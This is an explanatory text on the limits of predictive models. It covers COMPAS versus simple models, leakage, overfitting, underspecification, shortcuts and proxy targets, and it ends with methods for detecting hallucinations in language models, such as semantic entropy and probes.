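American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS, which collects 137 facts about a defendant, with a simple linear model that used two, age and number of previous convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS was 65.4% accurate and that the two-variable model performed almost identically. A model with seven facts reached 66.6%.

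Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that relatively few of the items COMPAS collects feed into its risk score, since many are used to plan a person's supervision or treatment, so the contrast between 2 and 137 is exaggerated. But Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, similarly found that a very short model can match COMPAS. Their own short model, fitted to the same data, reached 68% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

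Matching COMPAS's accuracy is a low standard. Police rearrested 48% of defendants in this dataset within two years, so a rule that predicted no rearrest for anyone would have been right 52% of the time. Chicago Policy Review reports that COMPAS predicted reoffending too often for Black defendants and too rarely for White ones, and that the two-variable model had a similar disparity. Both models also share the hospital software's target problem, because an arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what a person does.

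Lin and colleagues also found that measuring accuracy alone can miss the value of extra information. In two other datasets, they compared models that used five facts with models that used fifteen, adding facts such as employment and drug use. The larger models made about the same share of correct yes-or-no predictions but ranked people by risk more accurately. Few people in these datasets had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no guess was "no" for nearly everyone, with or without the extra facts.

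This difference is crucial when the decision threshold is low. The invented hospital treats patients at 8% and 3% risk differently, but both count as "no heart attack" at a 50% cut-off, so a model that can tell them apart would score no better on accuracy than one that can't. Anyone who claims a simple model is just as good should therefore show it at the threshold where people will act.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

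The largest contest of this kind used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American families since a child's birth around the year 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). Participants saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back part of the other half for the final scoring, so nobody could do well by fitting chance patterns in the data.

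The 160 teams that made valid submissions often used complex machine learning. Their score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average for everyone. At 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

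The organisers also ran a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

The scores could be low because chance decides much of what happens to a family, because the survey missed what mattered, or because about 2,100 families with known outcomes are too few for a model to learn from nearly 13,000 variables. A government with records on millions of people might get more out of a complex model. Salganik and colleagues limit their result to these outcomes, this data and this group of people.

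The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average error. The submitted predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and every team tended to fail on the same families. For evictions, the large errors were for families that had been evicted. An agency that wanted to help such families would gain little by switching between these models. It might do better to collect different information, or to offer help without trying to predict who will need it.

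### Large models against small ones

In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees on patient records from two American hospital datasets. Gradient-boosted trees are a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They ranked patients by risk much better than the language models did, and their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes more closely.

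The trees had the practical advantage of being trained on the outcomes of thousands of patients at the same hospital. They are not simple in Dawes's sense, though, so the study is better evidence for training on local outcomes than for simplicity. The language models are several generations old, and a current one might do better, particularly where the important facts are in a doctor's free-text notes. A short score cannot use those notes unless someone enters the facts by hand.

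Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested large models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter its genes (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, 2025). They compared these models with simple baselines, one of which predicted the effect of altering two genes together by adding the effects of altering each one alone. None of the large models beat the baselines. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have taken a respectable score as evidence that the large models had learned how genes interact.

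Given these results, anyone selling a complex model should report how a simple one did on the same cases. Simple models are not always enough, however. For example, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses cannot reliably find a tumour that might appear anywhere in a scan.

### Deciding when simple is enough

A simple model is enough when a more complex one does not improve decisions on new cases, including cases from the groups most exposed to error. A better average score may not change what anyone decides, and it can hide worse results for a minority.

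Suppose the invented hospital tries a short score and a large model on 10,000 new patients, 1,000 of whom have diabetes, using its usual 5% threshold and 19-to-1 weighting.

| Patients | Model | Missed heart attacks | Needless admissions | Total harm, in needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with diabetes | Short score | 10 | 150 | 340 |
| 1,000 with diabetes | Large model | 3 | 200 | 257 |
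| 9,000 without diabetes | Short score | 10 | 2,850 | 3,040 |
| 9,000 without diabetes | Large model | 15 | 2,830 | 3,115 |

Total harm across all 10,000 patients is nearly the same for the short score (3,380) and the large model (3,372). But the short score does noticeably worse for patients with diabetes, so by this test it is not yet good enough. The large model is not clearly the better choice either, because it does worse for everyone else. A hospital that looked only at the totals would miss these differences and keep the short score because it is cheaper and easier to check.

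The hospital's best next step is probably to add diabetes to the short score and test it again on different patients. It should also test more people with diabetes before drawing a firm conclusion, because the difference between 10 missed heart attacks and 3 could be partly luck.

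## When a model is too complex for its evidence

The invented hospital had a medical reason to add diabetes to its short score. If its developers instead gave a model every field in the patient record, some would appear to predict heart attacks purely by chance. A flexible model would use them, and its accuracy on past patients would rise.

### How overfitting happens

Suppose the developers test 50 useless facts, such as the last digit of a patient's phone number, for a link with heart attacks. They use the conventional 5% level, at which a useless fact has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 2.5 of them (50 × 0.05) will pass. If the facts are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

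A model that uses all the facts at once has the same problem. Suppose the developers have 101 patients and fit a linear model to predict how many days each one stays in hospital, using p facts that are pure noise. The training procedure can always use an extra weight to match some accident of those 101 patients. The average R² on the training patients is therefore p/100, although the model has learned nothing. For new patients, the average squared error is 99/(99 − p) times what it would be if the developers simply predicted the average stay. (This second formula assumes unrelated, normally distributed facts.)

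| Useless facts | R² on the training patients | Squared error on new patients, compared with predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 times |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 90 | 0.90 | 11 times |

As a model becomes too complex for its evidence, it does better on its training patients but worse on new ones. Developers therefore keep back a test set, a group of patients who play no part in training. The test score is an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on new patients only if no information from the test set influences training.

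### Leakage

In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 50 patients in two equal groups, with 5,000 measurements that have nothing to do with the grouping. The analyst picks the 100 measurements most strongly linked to the groups among all 50 patients, and only then divides the patients for training and testing. The average error on the held-out patients is 3%, but the true error rate is 50%, no better than guessing. The test error is too low because the held-out patients helped to determine which measurements were chosen, so the same chance correlations appear in their data.

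This is a form of data leakage, in which information or a relationship that won't be there in real use raises a model's score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. The table shows how each could arise with the invented chest-pain tool.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developers score the tool on the patients they used to train it |
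| Joint preparation of the data | They fill in missing blood pressures with an average taken over training and test patients |
| Choosing predictors on all the data | They keep the facts most strongly linked to heart attacks among all patients |
| Duplicates | One visit appears in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate predictor | The record includes a drug that doctors start only after diagnosing a heart attack |
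| Training on the future | They train on visits from 2024 and test on visits from 2022 |
| Related cases | Two visits by the same patient fall on opposite sides of the split |
| Unrepresentative test set | They leave out patients with unclear diagnoses, who are the hardest to judge |

All of these have real counterparts. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan describe predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Another left borderline cases out of a test of autism prediction.

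Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers in one review of legal research. These counts do not measure how common leakage is across science, because the list covers only fields where someone looked for leakage and found it. Not every affected conclusion is false, but leakage has got past reviewers at the best journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in Nature that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the error.

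Leakage can also make complex models look better than simple ones. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on predicting civil wars and found 12 that had used a test set and shared their full code and data. They found leakage in four, which were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a standard simple method. If leakage had affected four of the 12 papers at random, the chance of it being those four would have been 1 in 495.

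After correction for leakage, the complex models were no better than the simple ones in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Leakage affected the simple models too, but the complex ones gained more from it.

A clean test set can still be too small. One of the other papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to establish that the model outperformed the competing models.

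### Parameters and double descent

Developers can't identify an over-complex model by counting its parameters. The curve sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, but with a large enough value it oscillates fast enough to match any pattern of yes-or-no labels on suitably spaced points. A model with many parameters can also predict about as well as one with few. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained a neural network with 33,841 parameters on 500 simulated patients. It was 73.0% accurate on new patients, compared with 73.4% for a logistic regression with 6 parameters.

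Very large models can avoid the worst effects of overfitting, in a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases often falls at first, then rises as it begins to overfit. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training case exactly, and falls again if the model keeps growing.

In the hospital-stay example, with 100 useless facts and 101 patients, exactly one set of weights reproduces every patient's stay, and those weights are usually huge. With 1,000 useless facts, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Common training methods tend to find one with small weights, which spreads each chance pattern over many facts and so does little harm to the prediction for a new patient. If the developers choose the smallest weights that fit p useless facts, the squared error on new patients is 1 + 100/(p − 101) times the error from predicting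 the average stay. For 1,000 useless facts, that is about 1.1 times, the same as for 10.

Double descent therefore refutes the old rule that a model must have fewer parameters than training cases, but it doesn't show that larger models are better. In this example there was nothing to learn, so the second descent only brings the error back towards that of predicting the average. In other problems, a very large model may have a higher or lower error than a good small one, and only a test on new cases can show which. Double descent also concerns average error, and models with the same average error can estimate very different risks for the same patient.

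### Equally good models that disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The equation a + b = 10 is similar, since it has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Which model the developers get may depend on the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with first describing the phenomenon, which he called the "Rashomon effect" after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

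Suppose, in the invented hospital's records, nearly every breathless patient arrived by ambulance, and nearly every patient who arrived by ambulance was breathless. One version of the chest-pain tool bases its estimate partly on arrival by ambulance, and another uses breathlessness instead. They give similar results for almost everyone, so they are equally accurate on the test set. For a breathless patient who arrives by taxi, however, the first version gives a risk of 3% and the second 8%, on opposite sides of the hospital's 5% threshold. The hospital has installed only one of them, so the doctor never learns that an equally accurate tool would have given the opposite advice.

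Miller and Blume measured how much such predictions vary with the training sample. They trained each type of model 100 times, each time on a new sample of simulated patients, and recorded the range that covered the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. The table shows the average width of that range for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | 500 training patients | 5,000 training patients |
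|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 6 parameters | 26 percentage points | 8 points |
| Neural network, 33,841 parameters | 49 points | 13–15 points |

Miller and Blume also kept the training data fixed and changed only the seed. With 500 patients, the network's predictions for the same group varied by about 14 points. They call this comparable to the effect of new training data, but it is less than a third of the 49 points in the table, though still large for a change of seed alone. The logistic regression, fitted without randomness, gave the same predictions every time. The comparison somewhat favours the simple model, because the simulated risks followed a logistic regression, which left little else for a network to learn.

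Miller and Blume measure how often a decision changes by calculating the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree. If 70 of 100 versions of the chest-pain tool put a patient above 5% and the other 30 put the patient below it, about 42% of pairs disagree.

A wide range of predicted risks doesn't always change the decision. Miller and Blume also used records from a large trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, and a decision threshold of about 7%. The networks were again less stable than logistic regression, but much of their variation was among high-risk patients. For example, a patient whose predicted risk moves between 20% and 40% stays above the threshold, so the decision is the same.

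*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions of cardiovascular disease using records of 3.6 million patients. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, all 19 models did well enough across the population. But for patients whose risk was about 10% on a conventional calculator, one type of model predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%.

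The choice of model could change treatment for many patients. The University of Manchester's *'Revolutionary' algorithms underestimate risk to patients* reports that QRISK, a standard British risk calculator, put 223,815 patients above a 7.5% risk of heart attack or stroke. Machine learning models would have moved 57.8% of them, about 129,000 people, below that level.

Part of that gap arose because many of the models ignored the fact that patients change doctors. If someone left a practice after two years, such a model in effect treated the missing years as years without a heart attack, which lowered its risk estimates. Developers can correct that error with methods designed for incomplete follow-up. The wide range within a single type of model is harder to explain by this error.

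D'Amour and colleagues looked for hidden differences between versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They used records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the same measure of detection.

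The researchers then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records, and in a second version they also removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these records, but doctors order routine tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who worry them. A model can therefore learn the staff's habits as well as the patients' physiology.

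The scores fell and became more spread out. Two versions that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients or times in each version. These disagreements show what could happen if a hospital moved its morning blood tests to the evening, but they don't measure how often the versions would conflict in daily use, because the records had been altered.

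### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research by Zech and colleagues in which models trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's chest X-rays did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost without error.

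Suppose a developer combines 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A model that recognises only the scanner, and assigns a higher risk to every patient at the first hospital, would have an AUC of 0.78 without using any information about the lungs. At either hospital alone, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. A test set drawn from the same 2,000 images would not reveal the problem, because the scanner would predict pneumonia there too.

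D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they already suspect. In actual use, the model would have to classify lesions before any surgeon had marked them.

The ink marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so training pushes every version of the model toward using them, and a version that ignores them will score worse on the ordinary test. By contrast, when D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney records, a retrained model did just as well on ordinary test data. Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut like that without lowering the test score, if someone thinks to look for it.

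### When an extra predictor makes selection worse

Extra predictors can also make a model worse without causing overfitting. Of the two models that used cost as a proxy for need, the one with 150 predictors did worse than the one with 128. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers attributed this to the smaller model giving more weight to immediate medical need and less to future spending.

The same researchers looked at models that help judges decide on bail, which predict arrests because nobody observes every crime. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the arrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model that doesn't know the neighbourhood predicts a 7.5% chance of arrest for everyone. If the developers add the neighbourhood, the model predicts 10% and 5% and scores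 better on any test that uses arrests. But it now rates people in the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous as people in the second, even though both groups are equally likely to commit another crime.

The test set uses the same wrong target as the training data, so neither more data nor a cleaner test set will fix this. Developers have to check whether each predictor is linked to the outcome they care about or only to how that outcome was recorded.

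### Remedies for excess complexity

The most direct remedy for overfitting is more data. In Miller and Blume's simulation, using ten times as many patients cut the spread in predictions roughly threefold, from 26 points to 8 for logistic regression. This is consistent with statistical theory. Random variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the spread takes about four times as many patients.

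The number of patients with the outcome matters as well as the total. If 5% of patients have a heart attack, a sample of 500 contains only about 25 who do. Even the average risk for the whole group would be uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, before the developers separated patients by age or symptoms. A tool built on that sample can't reliably classify an individual patient's risk as above or below a 5% threshold.

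Regularisation makes a model less sensitive to its sample by penalising large weights. In the commonest form, the training procedure minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where the developers choose λ. For a model with one predictor on a standard scale and n patients, this multiplies the ordinary weight by n/(n + λ). If λ is 100, the weight shrinks by half with 100 patients but by only 1% with 10,000, so the penalty matters less as evidence accumulates. The price is some statistical bias, because the penalty shrinks genuine effects too. It is also not a complete cure, since all of Miller and Blume's models already used a penalty of this kind.

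Choosing λ creates a new opportunity for self-deception. Suppose developers try 20 useless models on the same 100 test patients, and each model has a 50% chance of being right about each patient. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. Nested cross-validation avoids this by keeping the choice separate from the final score:

1. Set aside a fifth of the patients.
2. Use only the other four-fifths to choose the predictors and λ, by making further splits within that group, and then fit the model.
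3. Score the model on the fifth that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every fifth has had its turn, and average the five scores.

With ten candidate values of λ and five inner splits, this takes 5 × (10 × 5 + 1), or 255, rounds of training, which is quick for a short score but slow for a large network. The result estimates how well the whole procedure works on patients from the same source, but it won't reveal a shortcut or a bad proxy.

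Developers can use the bootstrap to check whether individual predictions are stable. They draw a new sample of the same size from their patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and repeat the entire fitting process on it. After perhaps 200 repetitions, they can count how many of the resulting models put a given patient on each side of the threshold. If 70 of the 200 models recommend sending a patient home and 130 do not, the tool should probably show the doctor that the data do not settle the question.

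*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) presents a method that builds this check into training. The method reduced a measure of instability from 0.059 to 0.019 on data from the same heart attack trial that Miller and Blume used. The improvement was smaller on the SUPPORT dataset, from 0.092 to 0.071. On that dataset, 40% of the new model's predictions still differed significantly from the middle of the bootstrapped range, compared with 58% of the standard model's.

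Averaging the predictions of many versions also makes a tool less dependent on one random seed. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging isn't enough if many versions rely on a shortcut, because the average will rely on it too. They recommend stress tests, which alter something that shouldn't matter, such as the time of a blood test, and check whether the output changes.

### The argument for interpretable models

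Some researchers would avoid many of these problems by using interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, such as a short points score or a few if-then rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She contrasts this with the common practice of training a complex model and then using a second, simpler model to explain its outputs.

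Rudin argues that such explanations cannot be fully faithful, because if the simpler model always agreed with the complex one, nobody would need the complex one. If it agrees 90% of the time, it misdescribes the complex model for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Miller and Blume also point out that explanations can change when developers retrain the same model.

She also rejects the idea that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. Underspecification supports her argument, because if many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The corrected civil war studies and the two-variable alternative to COMPAS are consistent with this view.

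Caruana and colleagues (2015) described models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. In a readable model, a doctor could see the asthma term and remove it.

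The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, and that careful testing matters more than explanation. This is a good argument for requiring trials, but a weaker defense of a complex model when a simple one does equally well in them. A more limited objection to simple models is that short rules seldom perform as well as large networks on images or free text, although Rudin and others have built image models that explain a classification by showing similar training examples.

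It is also unclear how much a readable model helps people. In experiments on house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. A readable model can also be wrong. Robodebt's rule, a single division by 26, was wrong, though its simplicity let outsiders work out why.

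For data in a table, the evidence favours requiring developers of a complex model to show that it is better than a simple one. They should also report how much its predictions change when they retrain it. In radiology and other work with images, a hospital may have no adequate simple alternative, so it must rely much more on stress tests and trials at its own site.

### Complexity in language models

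Memorising training examples can make a predictive model overfit, but it can be useful in a language model that has to recall facts. A predictive model that memorises one patient's outcome may be wrong about the next patient with the same characteristics, whereas a birthday that a language model memorises stays correct. Extra capacity can therefore help a language model answer more factual questions correctly, but it won't necessarily make the model better at recognising which questions it can't answer.

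Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these two abilities are largely separate. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B just behind the tiny MiniCPM5-1B, with hallucination rates of 12% and 13%. If the names follow the usual convention, one has 3 billion parameters and the other 39 billion, so the rate barely changed despite a thirteenfold difference in size.

Size may even make errors harder to notice, since the larger post-trained models that Yeom and colleagues tested were more decisive when wrong. Companies seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of newer data and better training. Buyers therefore shouldn't treat a parameter count, or the word "large", as evidence of reliability.

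Language models can be underspecified as well. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. On most stress tests, such as those that added misspellings or irrelevant phrases, the scores varied much more, and a model's standard score was usually a poor guide to its stress-test scores. BERT is tiny by current standards, and repeating this experiment with a leading model would be expensive because it would mean pretraining the model several times.

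Leakage, where the training data includes the test questions, is also difficult to rule out. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found much of the wording and the correct answer online for 13.8% of them. This is weak evidence about any particular model, since a question can be online without being in the model's training data. They also estimated the effect on scores with a formula instead of measuring it. But the risk is reason enough for a hospital to test a language model on unpublished cases from its own records.

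## Measuring how sure an answer is, and deciding when to withhold it

Testing a language model on a hospital's own records shows how often it is wrong, but not which future answers will be wrong. To catch those, the software needs a doubt score for each answer that is usually higher when the answer is wrong, and a rule for what to do at each score. Researchers have built such scores from four kinds of signal.

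| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gave its own tokens | Almost none | They depend on wording as well as content |
| Confidence stated in words | Only the model's text | A few more tokens | The stated figure may not match how often the model is right |
| Agreement between repeated samples | Several answers to the same question | About ten more answers, plus comparing them | Errors that the model repeats every time |
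| A probe of internal states | Access to a model's internal numbers, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong | Little per answer after training | Cases unlike those in its training data |

### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If each token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a twenty-token answer 12%, so a long answer looks doubtful just because it is long. Developers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives both answers the same score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

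Averaging does not remove the effect of wording. A model may split its probability among "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI", so the probability of each term understates the model's confidence in the diagnosis.

Many tokens also have little to do with whether a sentence is true. Yeom and colleagues found that, in 500 longer answers from a Qwen model, the probabilities of the tokens the model generated barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a right one, was between 0.55 and 0.62. Adding up the probabilities of every name for the correct answer worked much better, but that requires already knowing the correct answer.

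A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the measure of confidence. This depends less on the answer's wording, but it still relies on the model to assess itself.

### Confidence stated in words

Anyone can ask an assistant how sure it is, even if the company that runs it hides the token probabilities. But the figure it gives, like the chest-pain tool's "about 2%", means little until somebody has compared many such figures with what actually happened.

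Training can make a model's stated probabilities more meaningful. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems to state a probability p that each answer was right. In one version, the reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If an answer's real chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. At a real chance of 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

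On hard mathematics problems, abstaining when the stated probability was too low multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2, averaged over all possible cut-offs, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-5. (Both figures assume that the paper uses natural logarithms.) On SimpleQA's factual questions, which it was not trained on, the small model was about as well calibrated as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although much less accurate. This calibration result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because well-calibrated probabilities do not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones.

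### Semantic entropy

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, the disagreement showed that at least two of them were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
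3. Find the share of answers in each group, pᵢ, and compute the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose the invented chest-pain tool answers ten times, and six answers blame a muscle, three the heart and one acid reflux. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded versions of the same diagnosis would also score 2.30.

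This is the simpler, "discrete" version. The standard version also weights the answers by their token probabilities. The two performed similarly, and the discrete one works with commercial models that don't provide those probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. P(True) scored 0.70, and both entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.69. A detector with an AUC of 0.79 might flag 72% of wrong answers and 28% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it would flag 72 wrong answers and 252 right ones. Withholding all 324 would cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 10% to about 4%, but users would lose about a third of the answers.

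The result depends on how the software groups the answers. One model, asked when a satellite television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. But small differences can matter. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation.

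For longer answers, the software splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the original claim. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, it takes a lot of computation, because a summary with ten claims and two questions per claim needs 60 more answers.

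### Probes of internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the answer is wrong. To train one, developers need many answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, a probe takes little computation to run. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a simple probe called SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per answer, whereas a popular method based on agreement had to run the model ten more times.

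Customers cannot see a commercial assistant's hidden states, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) proposes giving the finished answer to a separate "observer" model and reading that model's hidden states instead. Each probe works only with the observer, layer and numerical precision used in its training. The paper does not compare this method with a probe on the model that wrote the answer, so it is unclear how much using an observer reduces accuracy.

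### What the re-evaluations found

Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it is too early to call semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* does.

Part of the problem is how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its length or phrasing. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded the answers with a language model, which agreed much better with human annotators. Under the new grading, the AUC of perplexity, a measure based on average token probability, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one Mistral model on one question set. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the new score, but the drop is 31% relative to the old score.

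Semantic entropy held up better. Its average AUC went from 0.75 to 0.76 for a Llama model and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the Mistral model. But the average length of the sampled answers, a much simpler measure, did nearly as well when the prompts included five worked examples. Its AUC was 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a complicated detector may partly be measuring length.

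Some test sets also give the answer away. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six sets, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a program that used no information from inside the model and only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUC of 0.98.

The other two sets gave conflicting results. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled answers scored about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels did little better than chance. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the test portion had only about 100 answers, which may be too few to detect a weak signal. Semantic entropy also failed there, which doesn't contradict the results of Farquhar and colleagues, because they tested it on questions without documents.

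Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, explain why some earlier scores on RAGTruth looked better. In one of RAGTruth's three tasks, models write descriptions from structured data. One Llama model hallucinated in 86% of these descriptions and in about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUC of 0.71. A leading detector scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the same data, so most of its apparent skill could have come from recognising the task.

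When detectors trained on RAGTruth were tested on another dataset, SQuAD, their overall AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Probes sometimes transfer, however. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, and the reverse, and the AUC stayed above 0.85 for errors that varied between samples. Both sets consist of short factual questions, which probably made transfer easier. A hospital's questions about patient records may be much less like the data used to train a probe it buys.

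Kim and colleagues found that detectors based on uncertainty tend to give higher scores to responses that already express doubt than to confident errors. Seven such detectors gave an average score of 0.61 to responses that expressed doubt, 0.54 to confident errors that persisted through every rewording of the question, and 0.43 to confident errors that some rewording could fix. A detector can therefore do well in a study that counts expressions of doubt as hallucinations but be of little help in catching confident errors. *The Illusion of Progress*, for example, counts refusals as hallucinations.

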